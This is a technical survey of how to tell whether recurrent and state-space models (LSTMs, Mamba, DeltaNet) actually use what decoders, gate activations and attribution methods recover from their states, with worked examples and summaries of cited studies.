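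Training may also require an agent to remember more than its decisions do. The agents in the maze learned to estimate future reward, which the algorithm discounts by 2% per step. That estimate depends on how far the agent has come, but the best move in the corridor does not. The paper notes that estimating future reward generally takes more information about the past than choosing good actions does.

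In a further experiment, the agents also observed up to four quantities that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. During training, the state came to hold more information about the maze and less about the irrelevant quantities. Both trends continued long after the agents had found the best policy. With four irrelevant quantities, however, the state still held more information about them than about the maze. The shorter maze has only 102 possible situations, which take at most 6.7 bits to specify, whereas the four drifting quantities can take far more. The change over training is therefore a better sign of what the task requires than the amount stored at the end. It is easy to measure by running a decoder on several saved versions of the network.

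Information can even reach the output scores without affecting the choice. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the state holds a label $Z$ that is 0 or 1, and the model gives its two candidate answers the scores 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first answer, even though $Z$ can be read off the second score. Whether the model uses $Z$ depends on whether its "decision" means the answer it picks or the scores it assigns, and anyone who claims that the model uses $Z$ should say which they mean.

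### Pressure from other sources

An added reconstruction loss is the plainest case of pressure that doesn't come from the task. Suppose the state is a single number. The task is to output an input $u$ with variance 1, and an independent input $v$ with variance 4 is irrelevant to it. Training minimises the task error plus $\lambda$ times the error of reconstructing both inputs. If $p$ is the share of the state's variance that comes from $u$, the best estimate of $u$ has an error of $1-p$ and the best estimate of $v$ has an error of $4p$. The total loss is

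$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p) + \lambda\big[(1-p) + 4p\big] = 1 + \lambda + p\,(3\lambda - 1)$$

Below $\lambda = 1/3$, the loss falls as $p$ rises, so the state keeps only $u$ and the model solves the task. Above $1/3$, the state keeps only $v$. A decoder then reconstructs $v$ perfectly, but the model does no better at its task than always predicting the average.

With two numbers in the state, the model can keep both inputs, and any positive $\lambda$ makes it do so. Both errors are then zero, and they would still be zero if the task needed only $v$ or neither input. The docking robot is in roughly this situation, because it was trained to produce accurate past images whether or not docking required them.

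The threshold depends on the variances. If the irrelevant input has variance $\sigma^2$ greater than 1, the same calculation puts it at

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 - 1}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the state keeps the irrelevant input instead of the useful one when the irrelevant input's variance is more than twice as large. At $\lambda = 0.1$, its variance must be more than eleven times as large. Scaling both inputs to the same variance removes the problem here, because the total reconstruction error is then the same whatever the state keeps, so the task alone determines what it keeps. Scaling helps less when one irrelevant signal affects many inputs, as a change of lighting affects every pixel of a camera image.

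Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a similar conflict in real images. They classified small photographs with 45% accuracy using only the highest-variance components, which explain 90% of the variance in the pixels. Accuracy was 55% using only the lowest-variance components, which explain 20% of the variance and overlap slightly with the first set. A system with limited capacity that learns to reconstruct such images will first keep what is less useful for recognising them. These networks were not recurrent, but the reasoning does not depend on where the images are stored.

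The pressure to retain information can also come from other tasks. In the tense experiment, the pretrained word vectors brought in information that an earlier task had required. A network trained on several tasks may retain an input for one of them without using it in the decision under study.

### What good decisions require of memory

One can also derive what an agent's memory must contain from how well the agent performs. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that acts in one of several versions of an environment, which they call domains. The agent is not told which domain it is in, and its actions depend only on its goal and a memory computed from its history.

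Suppose that in two domains the agent has to pass through the same spot, but the actions that are good there in one domain are bad in the other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Let $g$ be the difference in value between good and bad actions at the spot, $\rho$ the lowest probability with which a nearly optimal agent gets there, and $\gamma$ the discount per step. If the agent arrives at step $t_1$ in one domain and $t_2$ in the other, then the distributions of its memory at the spot differ by at least

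$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\, g}$$

The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

A bad action at the spot lowers the agent's return by at least $g$, discounted by $\gamma^{t_i}$, and the agent reaches the spot with probability at least $\rho$. An agent that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a bad action on at most a fraction $\eta_i$ of its visits. It must act differently in the two domains, and since the goal and the spot are the same in both, only its memory can account for the difference. With $\rho = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $t_i = 10$, $g = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each $\eta_i$ is about 0.11 and the distance is at least 0.78.

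This theorem does establish use, because the difference in memory changes the action. The conclusion follows from the agent's success and the structure of the task, without any decoder.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues concerns decoders. Choosing well at one spot doesn't require a full model of the environment, so they assume more: from its memory, the agent could also estimate the best achievable value for a range of auxiliary goals. Each of these goals amounts to a question about the next step, such as whether a given action leads to a given square. If the estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, and the goals cover all the questions of interest to within $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$, then some decoder can recover the environment's local dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action) from the memory, with an error of at most

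$$2\,(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} + \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$$

If two histories lead to the same memory, the agent's estimate for any auxiliary goal is the same after both. Both true values lie within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ of that estimate, so they differ by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$. Moving from the goals to the exact questions adds at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ to this difference. Histories with the same memory therefore have nearly the same dynamics, and the decoder can return the dynamics of any one of them.

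The proof shows that if a memory is sufficient for the auxiliary goals, some decoder can recover the dynamics from it to within the bound. The converse doesn't follow, since a decoder can succeed on a memory that the policy ignores. Failure is potentially more informative, because if no decoder can reach the bound, the memory lacks something that the auxiliary goals require. But the failure of one trained decoder doesn't show that every decoder would fail.

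*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for agents with partial observations. Earlier theory showed that a belief about the hidden situation is sufficient for acting optimally. This paper shows that something like a belief is also necessary for a low average shortfall on a suitable range of prediction tasks, because the agent's memory must distinguish histories that require different predictions.

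Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork, with the goal at the end of the upper or lower arm. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The agent sees its position and goal but has to discover the swap by trying an action. For steps at the fork, they trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its memory and action, and compared the decoder's error with that of always predicting the most common next position.

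| Agent | Success rate | Error of the commonest guess | Decoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| No memory, but told of the swap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The decoder cut the error from 0.46 to 0.17 for the recurrent agent that received only positions, but did not reduce it for the agent without memory. A separate probe for the swap was at chance when agents first reached the fork, before they had received any information about the swap. On later visits, the probe was correct at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without.

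These results fit the theorems, but the agents' success rates are better evidence of use than the decoder's error. According to Yamin and colleagues, an agent without memory can succeed at most half the time, so the agents that succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes must have used what they had learned about the swap. The decoder's error also doesn't rank the agents by success. Among the agents that had to discover the swap, the one with the three-step window succeeded most often, but its memory gave the smallest improvement in error. With only eight training runs per agent, the differences in success are within the noise, so this mismatch is a reason to be cautious about such rankings but not a firm counterexample.

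### Weighting errors by their effect on the task

A plain reconstruction error weights every mistake equally, whatever its consequences. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for web-browsing agents that takes those consequences into account. The memory is an external store, but the scoring method also applies to recurrent states.

The system turns each observation into 1,024 codes with 64 possible values each. A predictive model guesses every code from the reconstructed history and the agent's actions. For each code, the system either stores the true value or lets the model's guess stand in for it. The expected damage from relying on the guess is

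$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j] = \Pr(\text{the guess for } j \text{ is wrong}) \times \mathbb{E}[\Delta_j \mid \text{the guess for } j \text{ is wrong}]$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in the loss on later questions when the guess replaces code $j$. A correct guess changes nothing, so only wrong guesses contribute. Zeng and colleagues estimate the probability from how uncertain the predictive model is. To estimate the damage, they replace one code at a time in past data and measure how the answers change. The system stores the true value when the expected damage outweighs the cost of storage.

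In new data, wrong guesses for random codes did 166 to 176 times as much damage as wrong guesses for the same number of codes rated least important. The system recovered only 14.2% of the omitted codes exactly, yet on one benchmark the agent answered 60.18% of questions correctly, compared with 60.27% when it stored every code.

Zeng and colleagues also compared how much space different ways of choosing what to store took for the same effect on answers. Choosing by the predictive model's uncertainty alone took 42% more space than the full method, and choosing at random took 33% more. So the difficulty of predicting a code was a worse guide to its importance than chance.

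To apply this to a recurrent model, one can put the decoder's wrong reconstruction of $x_{t-k}$ into the sequence in place of the real input, run the model again and compare the outputs. The two factors need separate reporting, though. If the decoder rebuilds an input perfectly, their product is zero whether or not the model uses the input. The damage done by a wrong value is the factor that bears on use, and for an input that the decoder never gets wrong, the wrong value has to come from elsewhere, for instance from another sequence. In the invented examples, this second factor separates the cases that the reconstruction error confuses:

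| Input | Reconstruction error | Effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| $u$, which the output reads | 0 | Changes the output |
| $v$, which the output ignores | 0 | None |
| One of 20 inputs in a product | 1 | Reverses the output |
| One of 100 inputs in a sum | 0.99 | Changes the total by 2 |

Replacing one input at a time can still miss inputs that the model relies on. If a fact occurs twice in a text, the model may give the same answer when only one mention is replaced with a wrong one, but a different answer when both are. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has the same limitation, since it treats codes separately although omissions can interact.

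### Conditions for the inference

A low reconstruction error is evidence that the model uses an input to the extent that the error would have been higher if the model had no use for it. The most direct way to test this is to train a second network of the same design on a version of the task that doesn't need the input, then compare the two. If the second network's error is much higher, the first network's low error is good evidence of use. In the tense experiment, probe accuracy differed by only two percentage points between the networks, so the probe's high accuracy was hardly evidence of use.

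Without such a comparison, inferring use from a low reconstruction error depends on the premises. The network should have learned from the task alone, with no reconstruction loss and no pretrained parts that might have supplied the information about the input. The decoder should also have a lower error than one that receives correlated inputs, since the model may have stored one of those instead of the input itself.

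Capacity should be scarce, which researchers can test by training smaller and smaller networks until performance on the task begins to fall. Inputs that are still recoverable just before that point are the most likely to be useful. In the example with a single number and no reconstruction loss, the state keeps only $u$, and the inference from low error to use is correct. However, a larger network may solve the task differently, so findings from the smallest successful network may not apply to it.

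Even when all these conditions hold, a low reconstruction error shows only that keeping the input, or something that reveals it, reduced the training loss on average. The input may still not affect a particular decision, as in the example of the agent in the corridor.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds in its hidden state. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a language model's hidden state whether an agent needed to compress its history or recall something from it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, while predictions from simple facts such as context length scored 0.758 and 0.549. A separate controller then used the hidden state to decide when to compress. The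 controller works equally well whether or not the agent's own decisions depend on the signal, and the researchers describe their claims as predictive, not causal.

Recent tests have often found a gap between what can be decoded from a model's internal states and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts were decodable in all four models it examined, but changing the decoded directions had widely varying effects on the models' predictions. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), language models predicted symbols generated by two kinds of random process. For both kinds, a simple estimate based on pairs of neighbouring symbols could be decoded accurately from the models' internal states. Altering this estimate strongly steered the predictions for one kind of process but had essentially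 no effect for the other.

The closest case to the models discussed here is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network that solves puzzles by updating two internal states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode many variables relevant to Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles from those states. Removing the decoded directions affected the model's performance about as little as removing random ones, and far less than changing an entire state. The model may still use these variables, since it may hold other copies that the probes missed. But the probes' success did not indicate which parts of the state mattered.

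## What gate activations show, in LSTMs and newer recurrent models

An LSTM's gates set how much each cell writes, keeps and passes on at every step, so their values seem to show what the network remembers. The network already computes these values, so anyone who can run it can save them without training anything. Using them therefore avoids much of the doubt about a decoder's errors, which concerns what the decoder itself contributes.

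### The product of the forget gates

The LSTM's cell update is $c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, with the input gate $i_t$, the candidate $z_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$. The previous cell state has the same form, so one can substitute it:

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot i_{t-1} \odot z_{t-1} + f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot c_{t-2}$$

Repeating this back to the first step, from an empty cell state, gives

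$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big( \prod_{j=k+1}^{t} f_j \Big) \odot i_k \odot z_k$$

The direct contribution of step $k$ to the cell state is its candidate multiplied by its input gate and every later forget gate. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derive the sum of these contributions and compare it to attention, but with separate weights for each cell. Since no gate exceeds 1, a step's weight cannot grow over time.

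How fast it shrinks depends on small differences near 1:

| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A forget gate's average over time does not determine how much of a stored value remains. A gate that stays at 0.99 for 100 steps leaves 37% of the value. One that stays at 1 for 99 steps and drops to 0 once leaves none of it, although its average is also 0.99.

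Levy and colleagues also give good evidence that the gates matter. When they removed the gates from an LSTM language model, its perplexity rose from 78.8 to 126.1. When they kept the gates but computed each candidate from the current input alone, perplexity fell slightly, to 76.0. Results in question answering, parsing and translation were similar, so the weighted sum seems to account for most of the LSTM's performance in such tasks. Perplexity rose to 82.9 when they also stopped the gates from depending on the hidden state, which suggests that the weights carry some information about the context.

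### What the product leaves out

The sum divides the cell state among steps rather than among inputs. In an ordinary LSTM, the candidate and the gates at step $k$ depend on both $x_k$ and the previous hidden state, and therefore on earlier inputs. Suppose a network has to remember the number that follows a marker in a long list. The marker changes the hidden state, the input gate opens at the next step, and the number enters the cell. The sum assigns the cell's content entirely to the step with the number. But moving the marker would make the network store a different number, so the network relies on the marker too, even if the marker's term is zero.

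An open gate also doesn't show what passed through it. An input gate of 0.9 with a candidate of 0.01 writes 0.009 to the cell, while a gate of 0.1 with a candidate of 0.9 writes ten times as much. A network can also erase a value while the forget gate stays at 1, by writing the negative of that value. The cell then contains zero, even though the first write keeps its full weight in the sum.

Gates act on individual cells, but a hidden feature may not correspond to a single cell. For example, if two cells record the cube's position by whether their signs match, the gates show only how long each cell keeps its value. Also, if the output layer gives a cell no weight, or the same weight for every possible answer, opening that cell's output gate has no direct effect on the decision, though it can still affect later steps.

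### Gate plots

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) made early plots of gate behaviour in networks trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and measured how often each gate was in each range. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which they took as a sign of very long memory. No forget gate was below 0.1 all the time, so no cell ignored its past completely. No output gate stayed open or shut throughout. In the first layer, most gates spent little time in either range. They found this in all their models and struggled to explain it.

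The threshold of 0.9 is too coarse to establish long memory. A forget gate at 0.91 counts as right-saturated but leaves less than 0.01% of a stored value after 100 steps, whereas one at 0.999 leaves 90%. The cell values provide better evidence, because one cell's value indicated that the text was inside quotation marks for about 230 characters, although error signals in training reached back only 100 characters.

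*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) applied gate plots and decoders to the same network, a GRU with 15 units that read arithmetic expressions with nested brackets and had to output the result. The gate plots showed that some cells held their values much of the time, a few did so more often in longer expressions, and several made little use of their past. The plots did not show whether the network worked out each bracket separately and stacked the intermediate results, or kept a running total along with a record of whether to add or subtract the next number.

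Linear decoders for the intermediate results of both strategies supported the running total. Over 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the decoded values correlated with the running total at 0.95 and with the results of the other strategy at 0.52. The match was poor for right-nested expressions, so the network's method must differ somewhat from a plain running total. Still, the decoders distinguished the two strategies, which the gate plots could not do.

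The paper also discusses decoding information from the gates. Because gates act by multiplication, the decoder would probably have to be nonlinear, and it might then compute features that the network doesn't use.

Other researchers have used gate plots mainly to form hypotheses. Wang and colleagues, studying networks with external memory, guessed at the networks' strategies partly from gates that changed sharply at the end-of-input symbol and, in arithmetic, at plus and minus signs. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) reports clear differences between the gates of a baseline model and those of one given extra guidance in training, but interprets them only tentatively. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a display tool for gates, hidden states or cell states, and found the cell states easier to work with.

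### From the output back to the gates

Plots of this kind treat all gates alike, whether or not their cells matter for the output. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, therefore measured how much each cell contributes to the output. Their network receives camera images of a circular maze and chooses among five actions to tilt the maze and steer a ball to the centre. The score of action $a$ is a weighted sum over the cells, in which cell $j$ contributes $W_{aj} h_{t,j}$, so even a cell with a large activation adds little if its weight is small. After setting negative contributions to zero, Lee and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the cells supplied half of the chosen action's score at any one step. Some cells contributed only while the ball was in a particular ring of the maze.

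Lee and colleagues then measured the delay between a cell's gate opening and the cell's contribution. Over 40 simulated runs, the delay was 10 steps or less in the outer rings but could exceed 20 near the centre. This seemed to match another experiment, in which they stopped passing the state from one step to the next. The network still moved the ball inward, but took longer to get it through the innermost opening than through the outer ones. They conclude that the network relies on memory near the centre, though the innermost opening may simply be harder to get through.

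A cell's hidden state is its output gate times $\tanh(c_t)$, so a cell can hardly contribute before its output gate opens, and the order of events is partly built into the measure. The output gate controls when the network reads a cell, so in the example that Lee and colleagues plot, which uses the output gate, the delay doesn't give the age of the information behind the action. To find when that information was written, one would have to follow the input and forget gates back. Lee and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, but their first step is worth adopting because it excludes cells to which the output layer gives little weight.

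### Counting brackets without saturated gates

A network can remember something without any readable pattern in its gates. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, trained LSTMs to judge whether the brackets in a string were balanced, which requires keeping count of the open ones. They plotted the states of a ten-unit LSTM as it read one such string. The count was visible in the hidden state and, less clearly, in the cell state. The gates were not saturated, and both the hidden and cell states drifted over the string.

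They also trained a variant that restricts the hidden state to mixtures of a few learned vectors and gives the gates direct access to the cell state. In this network, the gates were saturated and one component of the cell state held a clean count. The hidden state switched between two patterns, one for accepting the string and one for rejecting it.

All training strings had brackets nested at most five deep. At a depth of five, the plain LSTM misjudged only 0.2% of test strings, so it could count without a readable gate pattern. On strings of up to 100 symbols with depths of 10 to 20, it misjudged 33%, compared with 0.1% for the variant. A version with the restricted hidden state but no direct access to the cell state misjudged 26%, so the restriction alone does not explain the variant's low error.

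The forget-gate product would probably describe the variant's memory well, but it would miss much of the plain LSTM's, because there the hidden state presumably carried the count from step to step by feeding into the gates and the candidate.

### Mamba's step size as a gate

Mamba has a step size $\Delta_t$, which each layer computes from the current token's representation. *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, proves that the step size generalises the gates of older recurrent networks. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, with $A = -1$ and $B = 1$. The layer computes a number $a_t$ from the input and sets $\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{a_t})$. It then multiplies the old state by

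$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a_t}} = 1 - \sigma(a_t)$$

With $g_t = \sigma(a_t)$, the whole update becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

In this simple form of Mamba, the step size controls both how much of the new input the model writes and how much of the old state it erases. A large step size increases both, while a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged. An LSTM has separate gates for these two operations, so it can add new content without erasing the old.

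Within a layer, the step size doesn't depend on the recurrent state, which removes one complication of LSTM gates. In upper layers, it can still reflect earlier tokens, but only through the current token's representation.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied this delay in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a name, then a phonebook, and then had to give that person's number. Because the name came first, the model needed to store only one entry, yet its accuracy declined as the phonebook grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. It also widened the difference between the step sizes at the right number's digits and those at other digits.

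To test whether the step sizes caused the improvement, Yarden and colleagues recorded them at the ten digits in a run with the extra word and inserted them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level with the word, and the opposite swap lowered it to the level without the word. Scaling the step sizes up at these digits brought accuracy close to 100%, and scaling them down brought it close to zero. The gates can therefore determine whether retrieval succeeds, which a plot of their values could not have established. Even at only ten tokens, the intervention changes about 72,000 gate values in one of the models, which has 56 layers with 128 gates each.

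The gates were a poor guide to what the model had already computed. Without the extra word, a probe on the token representations could reliably distinguish the right entry from the others only after nearly ten layers, and a probe on the gates only after several more. In these intermediate layers, the gates alone would suggest that the model had not identified the right entry, when it had identified the entry but not yet acted on that information. The gates were more informative about what the model stored. In a version with professions instead of phone numbers, probes on the recurrent state also recovered the right answer less well, and only in later layers, when the extra word was missing.

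### A weight for each past token

Mamba's unrolled update gives every past token a weight, as the forget-gate product does in an LSTM, but this weight also covers how the layer reads its state. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, write the output at step $t$ as $y_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, x_j$, with

$$w_{t,j} = \Big( \prod_{u=j+1}^{t} \bar{A}_u \Big)\, \bar{b}_j^{\top} c_t$$

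The product is the decay since token $j$. The other factor measures how well $\bar{b}_j$, the direction in which token $j$ wrote to the state, matches $c_t$, the direction in which the layer reads at step $t$. Within this part of the network, token $j$ adds exactly $w_{t,j}\, x_j$ to the output.

A token's exact contribution can be a poor measure of its importance. Jiang and colleagues worked with a hybrid model that answers questions about long videos, and wanted to keep only the most relevant quarter of the image tokens. When they ranked tokens in the Mamba layers by the size of $w_{t,j}$, average accuracy fell by up to 8.1 percentage points. When they ranked them by the match alone, without the decay, and reduced tokens in all layers, accuracy was 61.98%, compared with 61.97% for the model that kept every token. In some layers, the decay had given early frames a weight close to zero regardless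 of their content.

The weight is correct but covers only one path, from token $j$ through one layer to the output at one position. An early frame can also affect the answer through other layers, through attention, or through later tokens that have absorbed some of its content. Jiang and colleagues found evidence of this absorption by running the model on only the selected tokens. In one setting, the representations of these tokens differed by 45 degrees from those in the full run, compared with 22 degrees in a transformer. The attribution method *DeltaTrace* (2026) covers more of these paths by passing contributions back through the gates of successive layers.

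### The delta rule and its internal error

Networks that use the delta rule perform a reconstruction of their own at every step. Before a DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet layer writes a new key and value to its matrix $M$, it reads out the value that $M$ returns for the new key, and it then writes an amount proportional to the error. Rearranging the Gated DeltaNet update makes this visible:

$$e_t = v_t - \alpha_t M_{t-1}^{\top} k_t, \qquad M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t e_t^{\top}$$

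In plain DeltaNet, where $\alpha_t = 1$, this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M^{\top} k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, as *SWGDN* (2026) explains. The layer in effect trains a small linear decoder as it processes the text, and its state is that decoder's weights. If the key has length 1, the update multiplies the error on the current pair by $1 - \beta_t$. For example, if the value is the single number 1 and the matrix returns 0.2, the error is 0.8. An update with $\beta_t = 0.5$ reduces it to 0.4, and one with $\beta_t = 1$ removes it.

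Not all current models have such an error. Among the hybrids tested in *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Nemotron 3 uses Mamba-2. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) points out that Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 add new content without first subtracting what the state already returns. It also proposes separate gates for erasing and writing, so no single $\beta_t$ would describe both.

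The model already computes the internal error in every run, and this error can help find content that the state is likely to lose. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, measures how much a token changes the state by $\beta_t \lVert e_t \rVert$, which is the exact size of the write when the key has length 1. Cui gave each Gated DeltaNet layer an extra store for exact copies of the 64 tokens with the largest writes. Perplexity fell from 27.3 to 22.9, and the model got better at finding facts in long texts. A store for the most recent tokens helped less, and so did choosing tokens by the error or the write strength alone.

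The internal error concerns the current token before the layer has stored it, so it can't be read like the error of a decoder for past inputs. A high error with a large $\beta_t$ means the layer is storing a lot. A low error means the state already returns roughly the right value for this key, but it doesn't show which earlier token that value came from.

Liou and colleagues show that delta-rule updates unroll into the same kind of sum as Mamba-2, with $\beta_t e_t$ in place of the value. Each term depends on more than one token, however, because the error depends on what the layer stored before. Suppose a text states the same fact twice, with the same key and value, and the layer has $\beta_t = 1$ and no decay. If nothing interferes in between, the first mention produces a large write and the second produces none. Ranking tokens by the size of their writes would therefore credit only the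 first mention, even though the final state would be the same without it, because the second mention would then write the fact in full.

Decay distorts the error further. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet compares the new value with a memory that it has already weakened. If the matrix held exactly the right value and $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the error is still 10% of that value, even though the token adds nothing new. The same decay weakens the rest of the layer's memory, including pairs unrelated to the current key.

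Even an error of zero right after a write doesn't mean that the pair will last. Later writes alter it whenever their keys overlap with its own. If two keys of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, then 60% of the correction that a later write makes at its own key also appears at the older one. An observer who has saved the keys and values can track this damage by reading out the old key again at step $t$:

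$$E_{t,j} = \lVert v_j - M_t^{\top} k_j \rVert^2$$

This is a reconstruction error for step $j$ that requires no trained decoder and reads the matrix the same way the layer does. The error just before the write, $\lVert e_j \rVert^2$, is a natural baseline, since it measures how well the state returned the value before the token arrived. But $v_j$ is a learned projection that may omit much of the token's representation, and another decoder might recover more from the same matrix. A low $E_{t,j}$ means only that the layer would return the value for that exact key. If no later query resembles the key, the layer never uses the value.

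### Gates and decoders together

Saving gate values takes almost no extra computation, and they show the exact steps at which a cell could take in new content and lost its old content. A decoder has to be trained separately for each target, but it can recover a specific item, such as a letter or a position, even when the network has spread it over many cells.

Gate activations and reconstruction errors are most informative when they disagree. Suppose a decoder recovers an input from 100 steps ago, although the product of the forget gates since then is close to zero in every cell, so the input's direct contribution has disappeared. Either the network carried the information through the hidden state and wrote it to the cells again later, or the decoder reconstructed the input from more recent ones that resemble it. A second decoder that receives those recent inputs but not the state can help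 distinguish these explanations.

Conversely, the decoder may fail even when the product is close to 1. The network may have written almost nothing at that step, in which case $i_k \odot z_k$ is close to 0. If it wrote something substantial, a later write may have cancelled it, or the cell state may still contain the input in a form that this decoder can't recover.

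## What attribution methods show about past inputs

Gate values and reconstruction errors describe the model's state, regardless of how the model uses it. Attribution methods trace one output of the model, such as the score for the cup that the robot arm lifts, back to earlier inputs.

Write $y$ for the output and $x_i$ for the input at step $i$. The simplest method takes the size of the gradient:

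$$G_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient of the output $y$ with respect to an input $x_i$ measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in that input. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all inputs. Many researchers multiply the signed gradient by the input, $x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$. In a linear model without a constant term, this product equals the amount the input adds to the output.

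Occlusion replaces one input, usually with zero, and runs the model again:

$$O_i = y(x) - y(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

Setting an input to zero measures how much the output depends on the model receiving that input at all. The result can differ greatly from the gradient, which measures the effect of a small change in the input. If the output is $\tanh(5x)$ and $x = 1$, the gradient is only 0.0009 because the curve is nearly flat there, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.9999.

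Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The method divides the difference between $y(x)$ and $y(x')$ among the inputs, and the shares add up to exactly that difference. In the $\tanh$ example with a baseline of zero, the only input gets 0.9999.

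Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's value and passes it backward through the network, so that each layer receives roughly the same total. It asks how much of this particular output came through each input. If a unit $k$ computes a weighted sum of activations $a_j$ with weights $w_{jk}$, its relevance $R_k$ goes back to the activations in proportion to what each added:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

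The small number $\epsilon_k$ keeps the denominator away from zero. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which needs a separate rule. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving the gate nothing and the signal everything:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

They argue that the gate has already had its effect, because its value determines how much of the signal reaches the output and so how much relevance comes back to the product.

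### A product of twenty inputs

The network that keeps a running product of twenty inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, is a good test of attribution methods because we know how much each input matters. Changing the sign of any one input reverses the output, so all twenty are equally important, even though a decoder can't reconstruct any of them from the final state.

The gradient for each input is the product of the other nineteen, so its size is always 1. Multiplying it by the input always gives $y$, so the inputs' supposed shares of the output add up to $20y$. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found the same effect on a smaller scale in Mamba, where gradient times input doubles the relevance when a block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

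With a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients, each gradient at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{19}$ times its value at $x$. Since $\int_0^1 \alpha^{19}\, d\alpha = 1/20$, the method attributes $y/20$ to each input, and these attributions add up to $y$.

A baseline of zeros may seem natural, but zero never occurs in this task. Suppose the baseline is a sequence of twenty $+1$s, which does occur. Inputs that are $+1$ don't change along the line and get nothing. If $m$ inputs are $-1$, each of them gets

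$$\frac{(-1)^m - 1}{m}$$

This is zero whenever $m$ is even, because the output then equals the baseline's output and there is no difference to divide among the inputs. All twenty inputs therefore get zero, although changing any one of them could reverse the output.

Relevance propagation gives different results depending on which factor is treated as the gate. In the update $s_t = s_{t-1} x_t$, if the old state is the gate, the last input receives all the relevance. If the input is the gate, all the relevance passes back to the starting value $s_0$ and no input receives any. Splitting the relevance equally at every step gives an input at lag $k$ a share of $y/2^{k+1}$, so the last input gets about half a million times as much as the first.

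| Method | Each input gets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1 | 20 |
| Gradient times input | $y$ | $20y$ |
| Occlusion with zero | $y$ | $20y$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | $y/20$ | $y$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of ones, even number of $-1$s | 0 | 0 |
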